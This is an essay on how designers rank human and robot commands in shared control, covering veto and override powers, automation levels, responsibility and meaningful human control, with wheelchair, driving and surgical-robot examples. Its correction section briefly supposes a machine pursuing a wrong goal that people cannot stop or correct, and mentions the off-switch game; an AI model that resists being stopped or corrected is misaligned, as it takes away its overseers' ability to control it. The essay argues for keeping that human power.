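# Giving humans priority over robots in shared control: how to set the ranking and test it by costs and risks

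## What it means for a human to outrank a robot

Many robots take commands from both a person and their own software. For example, a wheelchair user pushes a joystick while the chair steers around furniture, and a driver and a lane-keeping system turn the same wheel. The commands usually agree or complement each other, but designers have to decide which command the motors follow when they conflict. A common choice is the human-first rule, under which the human's command prevails unless someone has justified an exception. Engineers, ethicists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with technical systems) do not always mean the same thing by human priority.

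A human outranks a robot on a given decision if the human's command prevails when the two conflict. Suppose a remote operator is driving a small tracked robot through a damaged building. She sees an open doorway on her video feed and pushes the stick forward, but the robot's range sensor detects a surface forty centimetres ahead and the software commands the brakes. The operator outranks the software on this decision if the robot keeps moving, but not if it stops whatever she does with the stick.

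The designer has to fix this order before anyone knows whether the human or the robot will be right. The surface might be a hanging sheet of plastic, which the robot could push through, or a glass door that the camera does not show. The designer can't safely assume that the sensor is usually correct. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) point out in *Learning robots interacting with humans* that methods for steering a robot clear of obstacles in real time tend to become much less reliable as the surroundings get more cluttered. A damaged building is extremely cluttered.

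Some controllers seem to avoid the choice by mixing the two commands. A simple mix is

v = α·u_h + (1 − α)·u_r

where u_h is the speed the operator commands, u_r the speed the software commands, and α a weight between 0 and 1. With α at 0.7, an operator commanding one metre per second and software commanding zero, the robot moves towards the surface at 0.7 metres per second. That is a sensible way to smooth small corrections to a path. Here it produces a speed that neither side commanded, and if there is a glass door the robot hits it a little more slowly. The weight α measures each side's share of influence, which is a different thing from rank. To get a rank the designer must add a rule for conflicts, for instance that α drops to zero whenever the sensor registers something within half a metre.

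### Arrangements and layers

How and when human and robot conflict depends on how they divide control. In shared control, both influence the same action at the same time, so a conflict can arise at any moment, as it does at the doorway. In traded control, they take turns, and the likely conflict is over the handover. In supervisory control, the robot acts while a human sets goals, monitors it and steps in when needed, so conflict arises when she steps in. One robot may use all three in an afternoon. The operator drives it through the doorway with the automatic brake active, gives it control for a long corridor, then watches it map a room.

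A task also has layers, which differ in how quickly someone has to decide. The top layer consists of goals, such as which room to search or which route to take. The middle layer covers manoeuvres, such as passing a pile of rubble on the left. The lowest layer is motion, where the controller corrects speed and direction many times a second. Engineers often call these layers navigation, guidance and control, or strategic, tactical and operational. When they write "shared control" without qualification, they usually mean that the human and the robot share the lowest layer, often by both applying force to the same stick or wheel.

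A human can rank first at one layer of control and second at another. The operator of the tracked robot chooses the room, and no software overrides that choice, but the brake can override her motion commands. In a warehouse, the order can be reversed. Dispatch software assigns every robot its destination without input from the worker on the floor, but she can stop any robot by pressing a button. Calling either system "human-controlled" tells a designer very little unless the description also names the layer.

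But the layers affect each other. If the brake stops the robot at every doorway in the building, the operator can still choose a room, but she cannot get the robot into it. The robot's priority at a low layer can therefore make the human's priority at a higher one useless. Anyone who judges a system by its highest layer, where the human nearly always appears to outrank the robot, will miss this.

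### Four powers and the right to change them

Even within one layer, a human who outranks a robot may hold quite different powers. She may set the goal and leave the rest to the robot. The robot may need her approval before it carries out an action. She may have a veto, which lets her block or halt the robot's action but not replace it. Or she may have an override, which lets her replace the robot's action with her own command.

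If the human does nothing, a robot that needs approval waits, while a robot subject only to a veto goes ahead, so a distracted or overloaded person has in effect agreed. An emergency-stop button gives only a veto. A worker can use it to halt the arm but not to move the arm off a colleague's hand. An override requires more of the person using it, who must have a better command to give and a way to give it in time.

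Robots can hold these powers too. The tracked robot's brake is a veto over forward motion because it blocks the operator's command without substituting another movement. Many designs give both sides a veto. Either the operator or the robot can stop the robot, so "stop" beats "go" whoever issues it. Neither party then outranks the other in everything, and the ranking is between two kinds of command. This is attractive when standing still is harmless, but much less so on a motorway or halfway through a surgical cut.

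Besides the four powers, a ranking also depends on who may change it. The operator might have a switch that disables the brake, or only her supervisor might have the key. The European research project HAVEit (Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport) built cars with three modes, from light assistance to a highly automated mode in which the machine did most of the driving. In normal traffic, the automation could suggest a change of mode, but only the driver could make it. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the automation could switch itself to full control. The machine's braking and steering then took effect first for a few seconds, but the driver was still in charge because she could take control back.

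### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Engineers connected with that project proposed distinguishing four concepts. Ability is having the means or skill, including resources such as time, to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do, and it covers permission both to exercise control and to change who exercises it. Control is actually influencing the situation so that it develops as the controlling party prefers. Responsibility is a duty assigned beforehand and used afterwards to decide who is to blame.

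In an airliner's cockpit, control, authority, ability and responsibility don't always belong to the same person. The co-pilot may be flying the aircraft, and so has control. The captain has higher authority because they can take over at any time, though they may not be the more able pilot at that moment. If the less experienced co-pilot causes an accident, investigators will usually hold the captain responsible as well. Similarly, a person outranks a robot by having higher authority, even if the person contributes nothing to the motion.

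The engineers' main demand was that the four should match. If each is measured by the portion of the task that it covers, the demand comes to

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

together with the requirement that whoever had more control should carry more of the responsibility. The two inequalities rest on different reasons. To hold people responsible for what they had no authority or ability to affect is unfair to them. To give authority to someone who lacks the ability is unwise, because other people may get hurt.

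In the doorway example, the operator's responsibility exceeds her authority if her employer blames her for every collision but gives her no way to stop the robot. If the employer then gives her an override but her video arrives a second late, her authority exceeds her ability. The second fault is easier to overlook because the override looks like a concession to the human.

Matching authority to ability is an ideal, and its own proponents accepted an exception to it. In the HAVEit emergency, the driver's ability has collapsed, so by their principle his authority should shrink too. They still let him take back control, because liability and regulatory law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation. The principle can therefore conflict with the human-first rule in emergencies, where the stakes are highest.

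Even speaking of a robot's authority is problematic. Miller, a philosopher who writes on joint action by humans and robots, separates institutional authority from causal control. Institutional authority carries rights and duties, which often depend on moral rights and duties. If robots are not moral agents, that is already a barrier to their holding institutional roles in any deep sense. On this view, the brake that overrides the operator has only causal control, and the authority behind it belongs to the people who designed the robot or put it into service. The conflict at the doorway is then ultimately between the operator and an absent engineer. That seems right insofar as somebody chose the ranking and could have chosen another. But the ranking is still real for the operator, whose stick has stopped working.

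### Levels of automation, and robots as peers

Designers often describe a system by its level of automation, a scale that dates to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the ten-step version now in common use, the human does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs her. At level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to her.

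Levels 5 and 6 do give the human a specific power, approval at level 5 and veto at level 6. But across the whole scale, a higher level doesn't always mean a lower rank for the human. The tracked robot is near the bottom because the operator steers it continuously, but she ranks second to the brake, which can override her. The highly automated car is much further up because the machine does most of the driving, but the driver ranks first because he can take over whenever he likes.

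The scale leaves out other things that a ranking needs. At level 7 the operator learns what the computer has done, but the level does not specify whether she can reverse it. Level 6 gives her time to veto an action, but it does not distinguish half a minute from half a second, which may be too short for her to use. A single number cannot describe a system in which one party ranks first on goals and the other on motion, and it does not specify who may change the level. A level describes how much the machine does and how much it involves the human, so the designer still has to decide separately how to settle conflicts.

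Around 2000, Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur developed a different model, collaborative control, for driving robots remotely. They objected to treating the human only as a controller, and also treated her as a resource the robot could draw on. Human and robot settle differences through dialogue, more like colleagues than like master and tool. At the doorway, such a robot would send the operator a camera image and ask whether the surface is solid, rather than simply braking or obeying. It would use her answer, if one came, in deciding what to do.

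The model is appealing when each side has information that the other lacks, since a fixed order discards whatever the lower-ranked party knows. But it still needs a ranking for when the operator is busy with another robot and does not answer, or says the way is clear while the sensor still registers a surface. Fong and his colleagues let the robot modify or ignore unsafe advice, while the human set the overall strategy. This is a ranking by layer, with the human first on goals and the robot first on some of the execution. The conversation between them makes open conflict rarer.

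### How the question reached robot ethics

Ethicists approached this subject mainly through responsibility. An early point of reference was a German study in technology assessment by Christaller, Decker and colleagues (2002), *Perspektiven für menschliches Handeln in der zukünftigen Gesellschaft* (prospects for human action in the society of the future). In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008) took from this group a definition of robots as complex machines, with sensors and motors, that extend the human capability to act. They also adopted its proposal that when a robot that can learn causes damage, its keeper should have to prove her innocence. A keeper who had followed the manufacturer's instructions might be able to do so, and the manufacturer would then be responsible for the damage. The definition puts the robot close to a tool, which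 is consistent with human priority, but it doesn't specify how a brake controller should act.

Nagenborg and colleagues wrote as part of ETHICBOTS, a project that the European Union supported from 2005 to 2008. According to Capurro's *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), its agenda included the precautionary principle, the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems, and responsibility for possibly unintended military uses. Weber, Capurro and colleagues, including Thomas Christaller and the Italian philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, wrote the project's volume of case studies, *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (2008).

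Tamburrini came to the subject from the theory of machine learning. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) asked who should answer for damage by a learning robot, given the limits on predicting or explaining its behaviour. His later paper with Santoro and Marino traced those limits to the background assumptions that any successful learning needs, which remain conjectures about the robot's surroundings. A designer who ranks a learning robot's command above a human's is therefore relying on those conjectures to hold in a place where nobody has tested them. Amoroso and Tamburrini later addressed shared control directly in *Human Control Over Autonomous Robots*. They used autonomous weapons to ask whether a robot may acceptably make certain decisions at all, and surgical robots to ask who is responsible when human and machine share control. Both cases led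 them to call for meaningful human control, roughly control strong enough that the system responds to human reasons and its conduct can be traced to a responsible person.

An approach can show concern for human responsibility without settling whose command wins. Nagenborg and colleagues call their approach human-centred, meaning that robots are not persons and have no rights of their own. One can accept that and still want the brake to override the operator, to protect whoever is behind the door. Nagenborg and colleagues also resist the intuition that only humans should make grave decisions. They cite American rulings from 1975 and 1981 under which a pilot may be negligent for failing to use the autopilot in a crisis, even though he has the authority to fly by hand.

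The plainest statement of human priority is a guideline from human-factors research, discussed by Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2003, that the human must remain the final authority over the automation. As worded, it is stricter than the human-first rule because it allows no exceptions. The human-first rule is a default that does allow them, so it needs a test of when an exception is justified. One obvious test is to compare the expected cost of each ranking, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Neither the guideline nor the survey by Nagenborg and colleagues provides such a test, so a designer who uses one has to defend it on its own merits.

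## The arguments for putting humans first, and the objections

Comparing expected costs can overturn the human-first rule only if the reasons for it are about costs, as some are. One argument for letting the operator of the tracked robot override the brake is that she makes fewer mistakes, which would no longer be true if a better brake made fewer mistakes than she does. Another is that only a person can be held responsible for an injury, and improving the brake would not affect that argument.

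Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, distinguished factual objections to autonomous weapons from objections of principle. Some critics object that robots of the near future cannot tell combatants from civilians as the laws of war require. Others object that no machine, however advanced, should control whether a human being lives or dies. Better target recognition would answer the first objection but not the second.

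The four arguments for giving humans priority are based on competence, responsibility, self-determination and correction. They differ in how much they depend on results and in which people they favour.

### Competence

The simplest argument is that people cope better with the unforeseen. A robot's software handles the situations its designers anticipated, while a person can draw on a lifetime of other experience. Human and robot will mostly agree in familiar situations, so a conflict is a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. The human is then more likely to be right, and whoever is more likely to be right should have the final say.

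In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) argues that computers excel at calculation and people at social and moral judgement. A self-driving car's software may classify both a child and a rolling dustbin as "dynamic obstacles". Parks relies on cases and the ethics of care rather than data on how often people and robots err, so the claim still needs testing. But there is a real mechanism behind it, because software can rely on irrelevant cues. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but only by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf, an error that nobody who knows dogs would make.

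The weakest premise is that a conflict between operator and robot signals an unfamiliar situation. People also disagree with machines because they are tired or not paying attention. In an invented example, a robot and an operator face the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 980 are routine and 20 are novel. The robot gets every routine decision right and half of the novel ones. The operator gets 18 of the novel ones right but 48 of the routine ones wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 58 times. The operator is right in 9 of the 10 disagreements over novel cases and wrong in all 48 over routine ones. Human priority therefore works well in novel situations but badly overall, unless someone can tell at the time whether a situation is novel.

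Even in novel situations, people may do worse than machines. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Faced with many alarms, the operators concluded that too much water was flowing. They overrode the automatic safety system and switched off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Nobody had planned for this combination of faults, and the operators, who had priority over the automatic system, made the accident much worse.

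A defender can reply that the operators lacked information, not judgement. The automated system received the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct display of it. The operators had to infer the level from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument conditional. People handle surprises better when they can find out what is going on, and whether they can depends on the particular control room and crew. The competence argument therefore rests entirely on results. If a robot does better on some decision, including in unusual cases, then on grounds of competence the robot should have priority.

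### Responsibility

After a serious harm, someone should be able to explain what happened, apologise, make amends and perhaps accept punishment. A robot can do none of these things, and it is unfair to demand them of a person who had no control over the outcome. So a person must have control over any decision that could cause serious harm. This is true however high the robot's success rate is, because even a very safe robot will occasionally hurt someone.

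One can hold that robots act and still deny that they can answer for what they do. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grants an automated car several grades of agency. It pursues a destination using information from its sensors, follows traffic rules, and acts under the supervision of someone who can stop it or take over. But it cannot understand criticism of its driving, or defend or change its conduct in response. Nyholm compares it to a child who robs a bank on an adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises, ready to give orders, and we hold the adult responsible.

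Nyholm uses this picture against the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing by such a weapon, because the programmers cannot predict what it will do, the commander's orders do not fully determine what it does, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. In his view, a person who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does. There would be a real gap if a robot appeared on the battlefield by itself, but officers and engineers put military robots there, set their goals and update them.

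The harder problem is deciding which human should be held responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. These can be different people. For example, a car owner chooses the destination, while the company that updates the software determines how the car gets there. Ownership and professional roles also matter, and Nyholm does not claim to have a formula for weighing these factors.

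### Meaningful human control

The responsibility argument needs an account of how much control is enough, since neither being present nor pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on is sufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia may not respond to reasons, and a victim of brainwashing acts on a process that is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the robot as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions that a design must meet.

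Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different. It should register children at a target if they are there and not if they are absent, and its conduct should change if the commander's reasons for attacking changed. The wolf classifier fails this test because its answers depended on the snow rather than the animal. No real sensor passes perfectly, so someone has to decide how reliable the response must be.

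Their tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink. The condition is hard to meet in practice. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general would have to assess before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with humanitarian law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its monitors are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could do all this merely because an official procedure told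 them to.

Neither condition gives the operator the final say. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a system can be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, provided it tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. The doorway brake could qualify if an engineer installed it to protect whoever might be behind the door, it responds reliably to solid surfaces, and she understands its limits and accepts that she must answer for it. The brake could then override the operator without any loss of meaningful human control. So the responsibility argument shows that people must control and answer for the ranking, but it requires the operator's command to win only where no one involved earlier, such as a designer, can answer for the robot's command.

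### The supervisor as crumple zone

The most damaging objection to the responsibility argument, found in Elish's work, is that giving a human priority may create someone to blame without putting anyone in control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a complex system by taking the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it.

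Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had tested valves under instructions that cut corners to save money and time. Because the operators could override the pumps, it was easy to focus on the operators and overlook the people behind these earlier decisions.

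Experiments suggest that this tendency is not limited to newspapers. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about mistakes in bank lending, each with 296 to 602 participants. Participants read about a team of two in which it was unclear who had caused the mistake, and rated one human member's responsibility out of 100. They gave that person 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that person themselves. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that the AI had less autonomy. They did not preregister the studies, which used vignettes about loans, so the numbers may not carry over to robots.

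Findings on moving machines are less consistent. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even though the automation shared control or limited their ability to intervene. It also cites a study in which participants held manufacturers and government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated drone through ten critical situations to test a support system that restricted the available interventions. Participants' judgements of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not differ between conditions, so restricting the overseer's options apparently did not make the developer seem more responsible.

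The reply is that nobody's responsibility should exceed their ability, as the HAVEit engineers demanded. In the TU Delft interview *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction, applies the same principle to drivers of partly automated cars. The interview opens with the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla drove under a truck's trailer in Florida in 2019, ten seconds after he switched on the autopilot. Abbink says we cannot hold a driver responsible if he does not have time to regain control.

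This succeeds as a point of ethics. The responsibility argument included the premise that people should answer only for what they control, so it never justified blaming a nominal supervisor. Nyholm's account does need correcting, because it holds the driver responsible in a Tesla-like case on the assumption that the driver would take over if necessary, and whether the driver could is in dispute. But people can still blame the wrong person. Abbink reports simulation studies in which participants called the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. A designer who gives someone the highest rank therefore has to show that the person can use it, since supervisors often cannot. Otherwise it would be more honest to give the person a lower rank and name someone else as responsible.

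### Is there anyone to outrank?

Some sociologists object to any ranking because it assumes two separate agents. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue that the capacity to act arises within a network of people, devices and institutions, and that responsibility cannot belong to any one part of it. Their example is a boy with a compulsion to wash his hands. A wristband measures his skin conductance and heart rate, and when his stress rises it gives a gentle signal that prompts him to resist the urge. His reactions then shape the data the device uses. His therapists depend on sensor readings they cannot check. The boy's washing has become nearly automatic, and the wristband is meant to help him choose again, which makes it hard to separate his agency from the device's.

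Joint agency is a fair description of many shared-control systems. A driver who feels the wheel nudge her back into the lane soon steers differently, so both she and the software shape the path. But Kropp and Renner answer much of this objection themselves. They write that people can deliberately change technology while technology cannot change itself, and that people, never the AI, authorise its introduction. The claim that technology cannot change itself is hard to square with their statement that the wristband might adjust its own thresholds by learning. It is safer to say that people decide whether to allow such learning and can withdraw the device. Even under joint agency, the system still needs a rule for what the motors do when the operator pushes forward and the software brakes.

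The objection is valid only as a warning against looking just at the human and the robot sharing control. That is consistent with tracing responsibility, which may lead to a designer, a manager or a hospital. A robot would undermine the responsibility argument if it could understand criticism and make amends, but not merely by performing more accurately.

### Self-determination

Adults who can decide for themselves are entitled to control what happens to their own bodies, homes and lives. This includes making choices that turn out worse than someone else's would have. An assistive robot that feeds, moves or washes a person is acting on that person's body, so the person's command should take priority over the robot's, even if the robot would have chosen better.

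This argument favours the person whose life it is, who may not be the person at the controls. If a remote operator is driving a care robot in someone's home, the argument supports the resident against both the robot and the operator. Parks similarly argues that a self-driving car that minimises expected deaths may still wrong a passenger who never consented to being sacrificed. He would have the car ask her in advance whether to protect its occupants, minimise overall harm or leave the decision to her. He compares good automation to a prosthetic limb, which is valuable because it restores a person's agency, not because it can move on its own.

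But few physical actions affect only one person. A passenger who chooses to protect the occupants is also choosing for pedestrians, who never consented either. As Parks notes, the risks of automated cars often fall on people outside them. The argument's defenders should therefore accept that it covers only decisions whose main effects fall on the person making them. It still covers many decisions, such as which spoonful to eat next, when to get out of bed, or which way to steer a wheelchair through one's own kitchen.

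It also leaves people free to give control away. Anyone who leaves a robot to water the plants autonomously is exercising self-determination, provided she can take the job back. How much control people want to keep is therefore partly a question for research. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of whom were women. The participants watched a video of a household robot and read descriptions of four versions of it: one that was fully autonomous, one that learned from the user's own demonstrations, one that a professional operated remotely, and one that the user operated remotely. They answered six questions about how much control, choice and responsibility they would feel with each version, then ranked the versions for eight household scenarios, six of which the researchers analysed.

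| Risk of the task | Scenarios | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Watering plants, fetching the mail | The autonomous and user-taught robots were the most popular |
| Medium | Playing a board game with an ill mother, feeding the dog | The user-controlled robot came first most often, with opinion split on second place |
| High | Preparing a snack for a child with allergies, fetching medication after surgery | The user-controlled robot came first by a wide margin and the autonomous robot last |

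Outside involvement reduced the sense of agency more than autonomy did. On a five-point scale, the researchers' statistical model predicts 3.4 for the robot the user controlled, 2.5 for the one the user had taught, and 1.5 for the autonomous robot programmed by the manufacturer. By the model's coefficients, the robot with a remote professional scores about 1.4, or 2.6 if the user fully trusted the professional. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of control over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. But the description of the user-taught robot also said that the user could take over with a controller, so some of its advantage may come from that override.

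The study's sample was tiny and young, and nobody used a robot. Physically disabled people, for whom many of these machines are intended, may want something different. The high-risk results also don't separate the desire for self-determination from judgments about competence. One participant explained, "I only trust myself here". Others ranked the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted they could control it well. The study supports the modest conclusion that the control people want varies with the task and tends to rise with the stakes. That is a reason to ask users about particular decisions before setting a single level of autonomy for the whole robot.

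The argument from self-determination doesn't depend on preferences, which can't prove an entitlement, or on results. A wheelchair that always chose a better route than its user would still be taking something from her. A separate argument does depend on results. Yang and colleagues cite research that links a greater sense of control to better health in older adults. If better health were the only reason to give people control, that reason would no longer apply if a robot made them healthier without giving them control.

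### Correction

Any robot may have a wrong goal, or one that was reasonable in the laboratory but goes wrong on the street. Good performance in testing does not rule this out, as the wolf classifier shows. A wrong goal gives the machine pursuing it no reason to stop, so the correction has to come from outside. Some person must therefore be able to stop or change the machine, and the machine must not be able to overrule that person.

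The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 illustrates the problem. According to American crash investigators, as reported by Parks, an Uber test car's sensors detected the woman crossing the road six seconds before impact, and its software then reclassified her several times. To avoid false alarms, the designers had made the software suppress emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, but the driver was not paying adequate attention. In suppressing the braking, the car did what it was built to do, and nothing in its program marked this as a mistake.

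Nyholm calls it imperative to use only systems that people can control and can update or at least stop. His examples include slow corrections. After one of its self-driving cars hit a bus in 2016, Google promised to improve the software's predictions about large vehicles. A passenger could not have made that change, so the power to correct a robot may belong to engineers far from it as well as to someone with a stop button.

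But the person with the stop button can have a wrong goal too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage may still have meaningful human control of it. Well-meaning people also stop machines that should keep running, as the operators did with the pumps at Three Mile Island. As a robot improves, a larger share of interventions will be mistakes, and at some point letting people intervene might do more harm than good. The off-switch game formalizes this trade-off by modeling mathematically when a robot should let a person switch it off.

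The best reply is that stopping a robot by mistake usually does less harm than being unable to correct one that has a wrong goal. If the robot has a safe stop, meaning a state it can enter at any moment without causing serious harm, a mistaken stop loses some time and someone can restart it. A robot with a wrong goal that nobody can correct goes on doing damage, and so may every other robot that runs the same software. This argument supports a veto and a right to change the system, but not an override, since a person can recognise that a robot should stop without having a better command to give. The argument is much weaker where stopping is itself dangerous. The risk from malicious people can be handled by keeping the power but restricting who may use it.

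The correction argument weakens as a system builds a long record of good performance, because the record makes it less likely that the system has a wrong goal. But the record covers only the situations that have come up. Before dropping the argument, designers would also need a reliable way to check what goal the system is pursuing.

### A default with a burden of proof

Together, these arguments support the human-first rule, with the burden of proof on whoever wants the robot's command to prevail in a particular decision. They don't support the stricter guideline that the human must always be the final authority. They also favour different people. Competence favours whoever is best informed, responsibility favours someone who can be held accountable, who may be an engineer, self-determination favours the person whose body or home is involved, and correction favours someone with a veto.

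An exception that puts the robot first is justified only if it meets each argument for human priority. The robot must make the decision better than the human would under the conditions in which conflicts will actually arise. A specific person must understand the exception and be prepared to answer for it. If the decision mainly concerns one person's own body or life, that person must have agreed. Someone must also still be able to stop or change the robot soon enough to matter. A cost-benefit analysis can settle whether the robot does better and can help determine how fast a correction must be, but it cannot supply the accountable person or the consent.

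The burden of proof should fall on those who want to give the robot priority. Many decisions lack good comparative data, and the default determines who has priority until such data exist. Giving the robot priority by default would ignore three of the four arguments for putting humans first, since only the competence argument fails if the robot proves to be better. The people who propose an exception also usually build or buy the robot, and they are better placed than its users to test it. Still, it must be possible to meet the burden with good evidence. While that evidence is being gathered, people may suffer from human mistakes that the robot would have prevented.

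The doorway brake nearly meets it. The operator's body is not at risk, an engineer can answer for the design, and a supervisor's key can switch the brake off. But there is no evidence yet that the sensor is more reliable than the operator's judgement in a building full of debris. Until someone tests that, the decision stays with her by default.

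## Dividing a task into decisions and ranking each one

Whoever wants to put the robot first has to make the case for one decision at a time, so a designer begins by listing the decisions in the task. An item belongs on the list if two parties could give the robot different commands about it. "Drill a hole" is too coarse, because a person may be better at choosing the spot and the robot better at keeping the drill straight. The designer then answers four questions about each item:

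1. Who can make the decision, meaning which people or programs have the necessary information and skill?
2. How quickly must someone make it?
3. Can anyone undo it, and at what cost?
4. Which people have a claim to make it, on grounds of competence, responsibility, self-determination or correction?

If the answer to any question is "it depends", the item is probably two decisions and the designer should split it.

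The second and third answers narrow which powers are worth assigning. If a decision is slow and hard to undo, the robot should need a person's approval, so that it waits when nobody is paying attention. If a decision is fast and easy to undo, the robot can act while a person keeps a veto or an override, since a late correction still works. If a decision is slow and easy to undo, almost any arrangement is safe, so the decision can go to whoever has the best claim to it.

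Decisions that are both fast and irreversible are harder, because nobody can approve them in time and a veto would come after the damage. The person has to set limits beforehand, which the robot then enforces.

### Which human?

The fourth question often has several answers. Suppose a robot is drilling into the outside wall of an office block. The operator guides the drill, the site manager chooses the walls and is responsible for the site, and people walk past on the pavement below. The passers-by have a claim because debris could hit them, but they can't control the robot and may not know it is there. Someone has to act on their claim in advance, for instance by fencing off the pavement.

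It is better to rank the manager and the operator separately for each decision than to put one above the other in everything, since the manager can't see the drill bit and the operator may not know which walls contain gas pipes. The manager's command then prevails on which wall to drill, and the operator's on where the tool moves. If anyone's "stop" overrides anyone's "go", nobody has to work out who is senior while the drill is turning, but the designer still has to name the person who may restart it.

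### A surgical robot, decision by decision

Surgery has its own scale of robot autonomy, which *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* (2026) compares to the levels of driving automation. At level 0 the robot only carries out the surgeon's movements. At level 1 it constrains or corrects them. At level 2 it performs a task that the surgeon has chosen, such as a row of stitches, under her supervision. At level 3 it also works out strategies, and she selects or approves one. A level 4 robot would perform a whole operation under supervision, and a level 5 robot would do so without supervision.

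Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) asked in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* what a surgeon must be able to do at each autonomy level from 0 to 3. They concluded that this depends not only on the level but also on whether the robot works on bone or soft tissue and whether it learned its behaviour from data. Going through the decisions in an operation shows why.

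The choice of operation is made slowly, and its effects are usually permanent. The patient's claim to decide rests on self-determination and the surgeon's on competence and responsibility, so the patient may refuse the operation and the surgeon may refuse to perform it. The robot needs no power over this choice. The patient will be unconscious for everything that follows, so her consent must also cover the rest of the ranking. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that patients may need to know what powers the surgeon has to override the robot, particularly while there are few statistics on how it behaves. They also suggest bringing in the robot's engineer if the surgeon can't answer a patient's technical questions.

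The cutting plan may come from the surgeon or from software. CyberKnife, a radiosurgery system, generates a plan that the surgeon must review and approve. Approval means little unless she understands the reasons for the plan and has time to compare it with alternatives. One approval can cover a whole operation on bone, because bone keeps its shape. ROBODOC, which mills the thigh bone for a hip implant, works from a plan based on a CT scan. Ficuciello and colleagues cite a comparison of 78 hip replacements in which robotic milling caused no fractures during surgery and gave a better implant fit than rasping by hand.

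Soft tissue moves as the patient breathes and bleeds. STAR, a research robot that sutured the intestine of an anaesthetised pig, adjusts its plan as the tissue shifts, and the surgeon who approved the original plan has not approved the adjustments. Changing the plan is therefore a separate decision to rank. A sensible ranking would let the robot make small adjustments subject to the surgeon's veto and require her approval for large ones. ROBODOC and STAR both carry out their tasks at level 2, but STAR needs closer supervision.

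The tool may also be barred from crossing certain tissue boundaries. Software can enforce a boundary by making the controls resist the surgeon's hand as the tool approaches. The robot may then act against something the surgeon consciously intends, and Ficuciello and colleagues conclude that she must be able to override it, with enough time and information to judge whether she should. But a boundary also helps catch a slip of the hand, which can cut an artery in a fraction of a second. Stopping the tool and moving the boundary should therefore be ranked as separate decisions. The robot should have a veto over crossing the boundary, because stopping the tool is fast and a failure may be irreversible. Moving the boundary is slower, and the surgeon should have that power through a deliberate act that a slip could not imitate, such as holding down a pedal. She has to check a boundary more often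 if the robot generated it from a learned model than if she drew it herself and knows what it protects.

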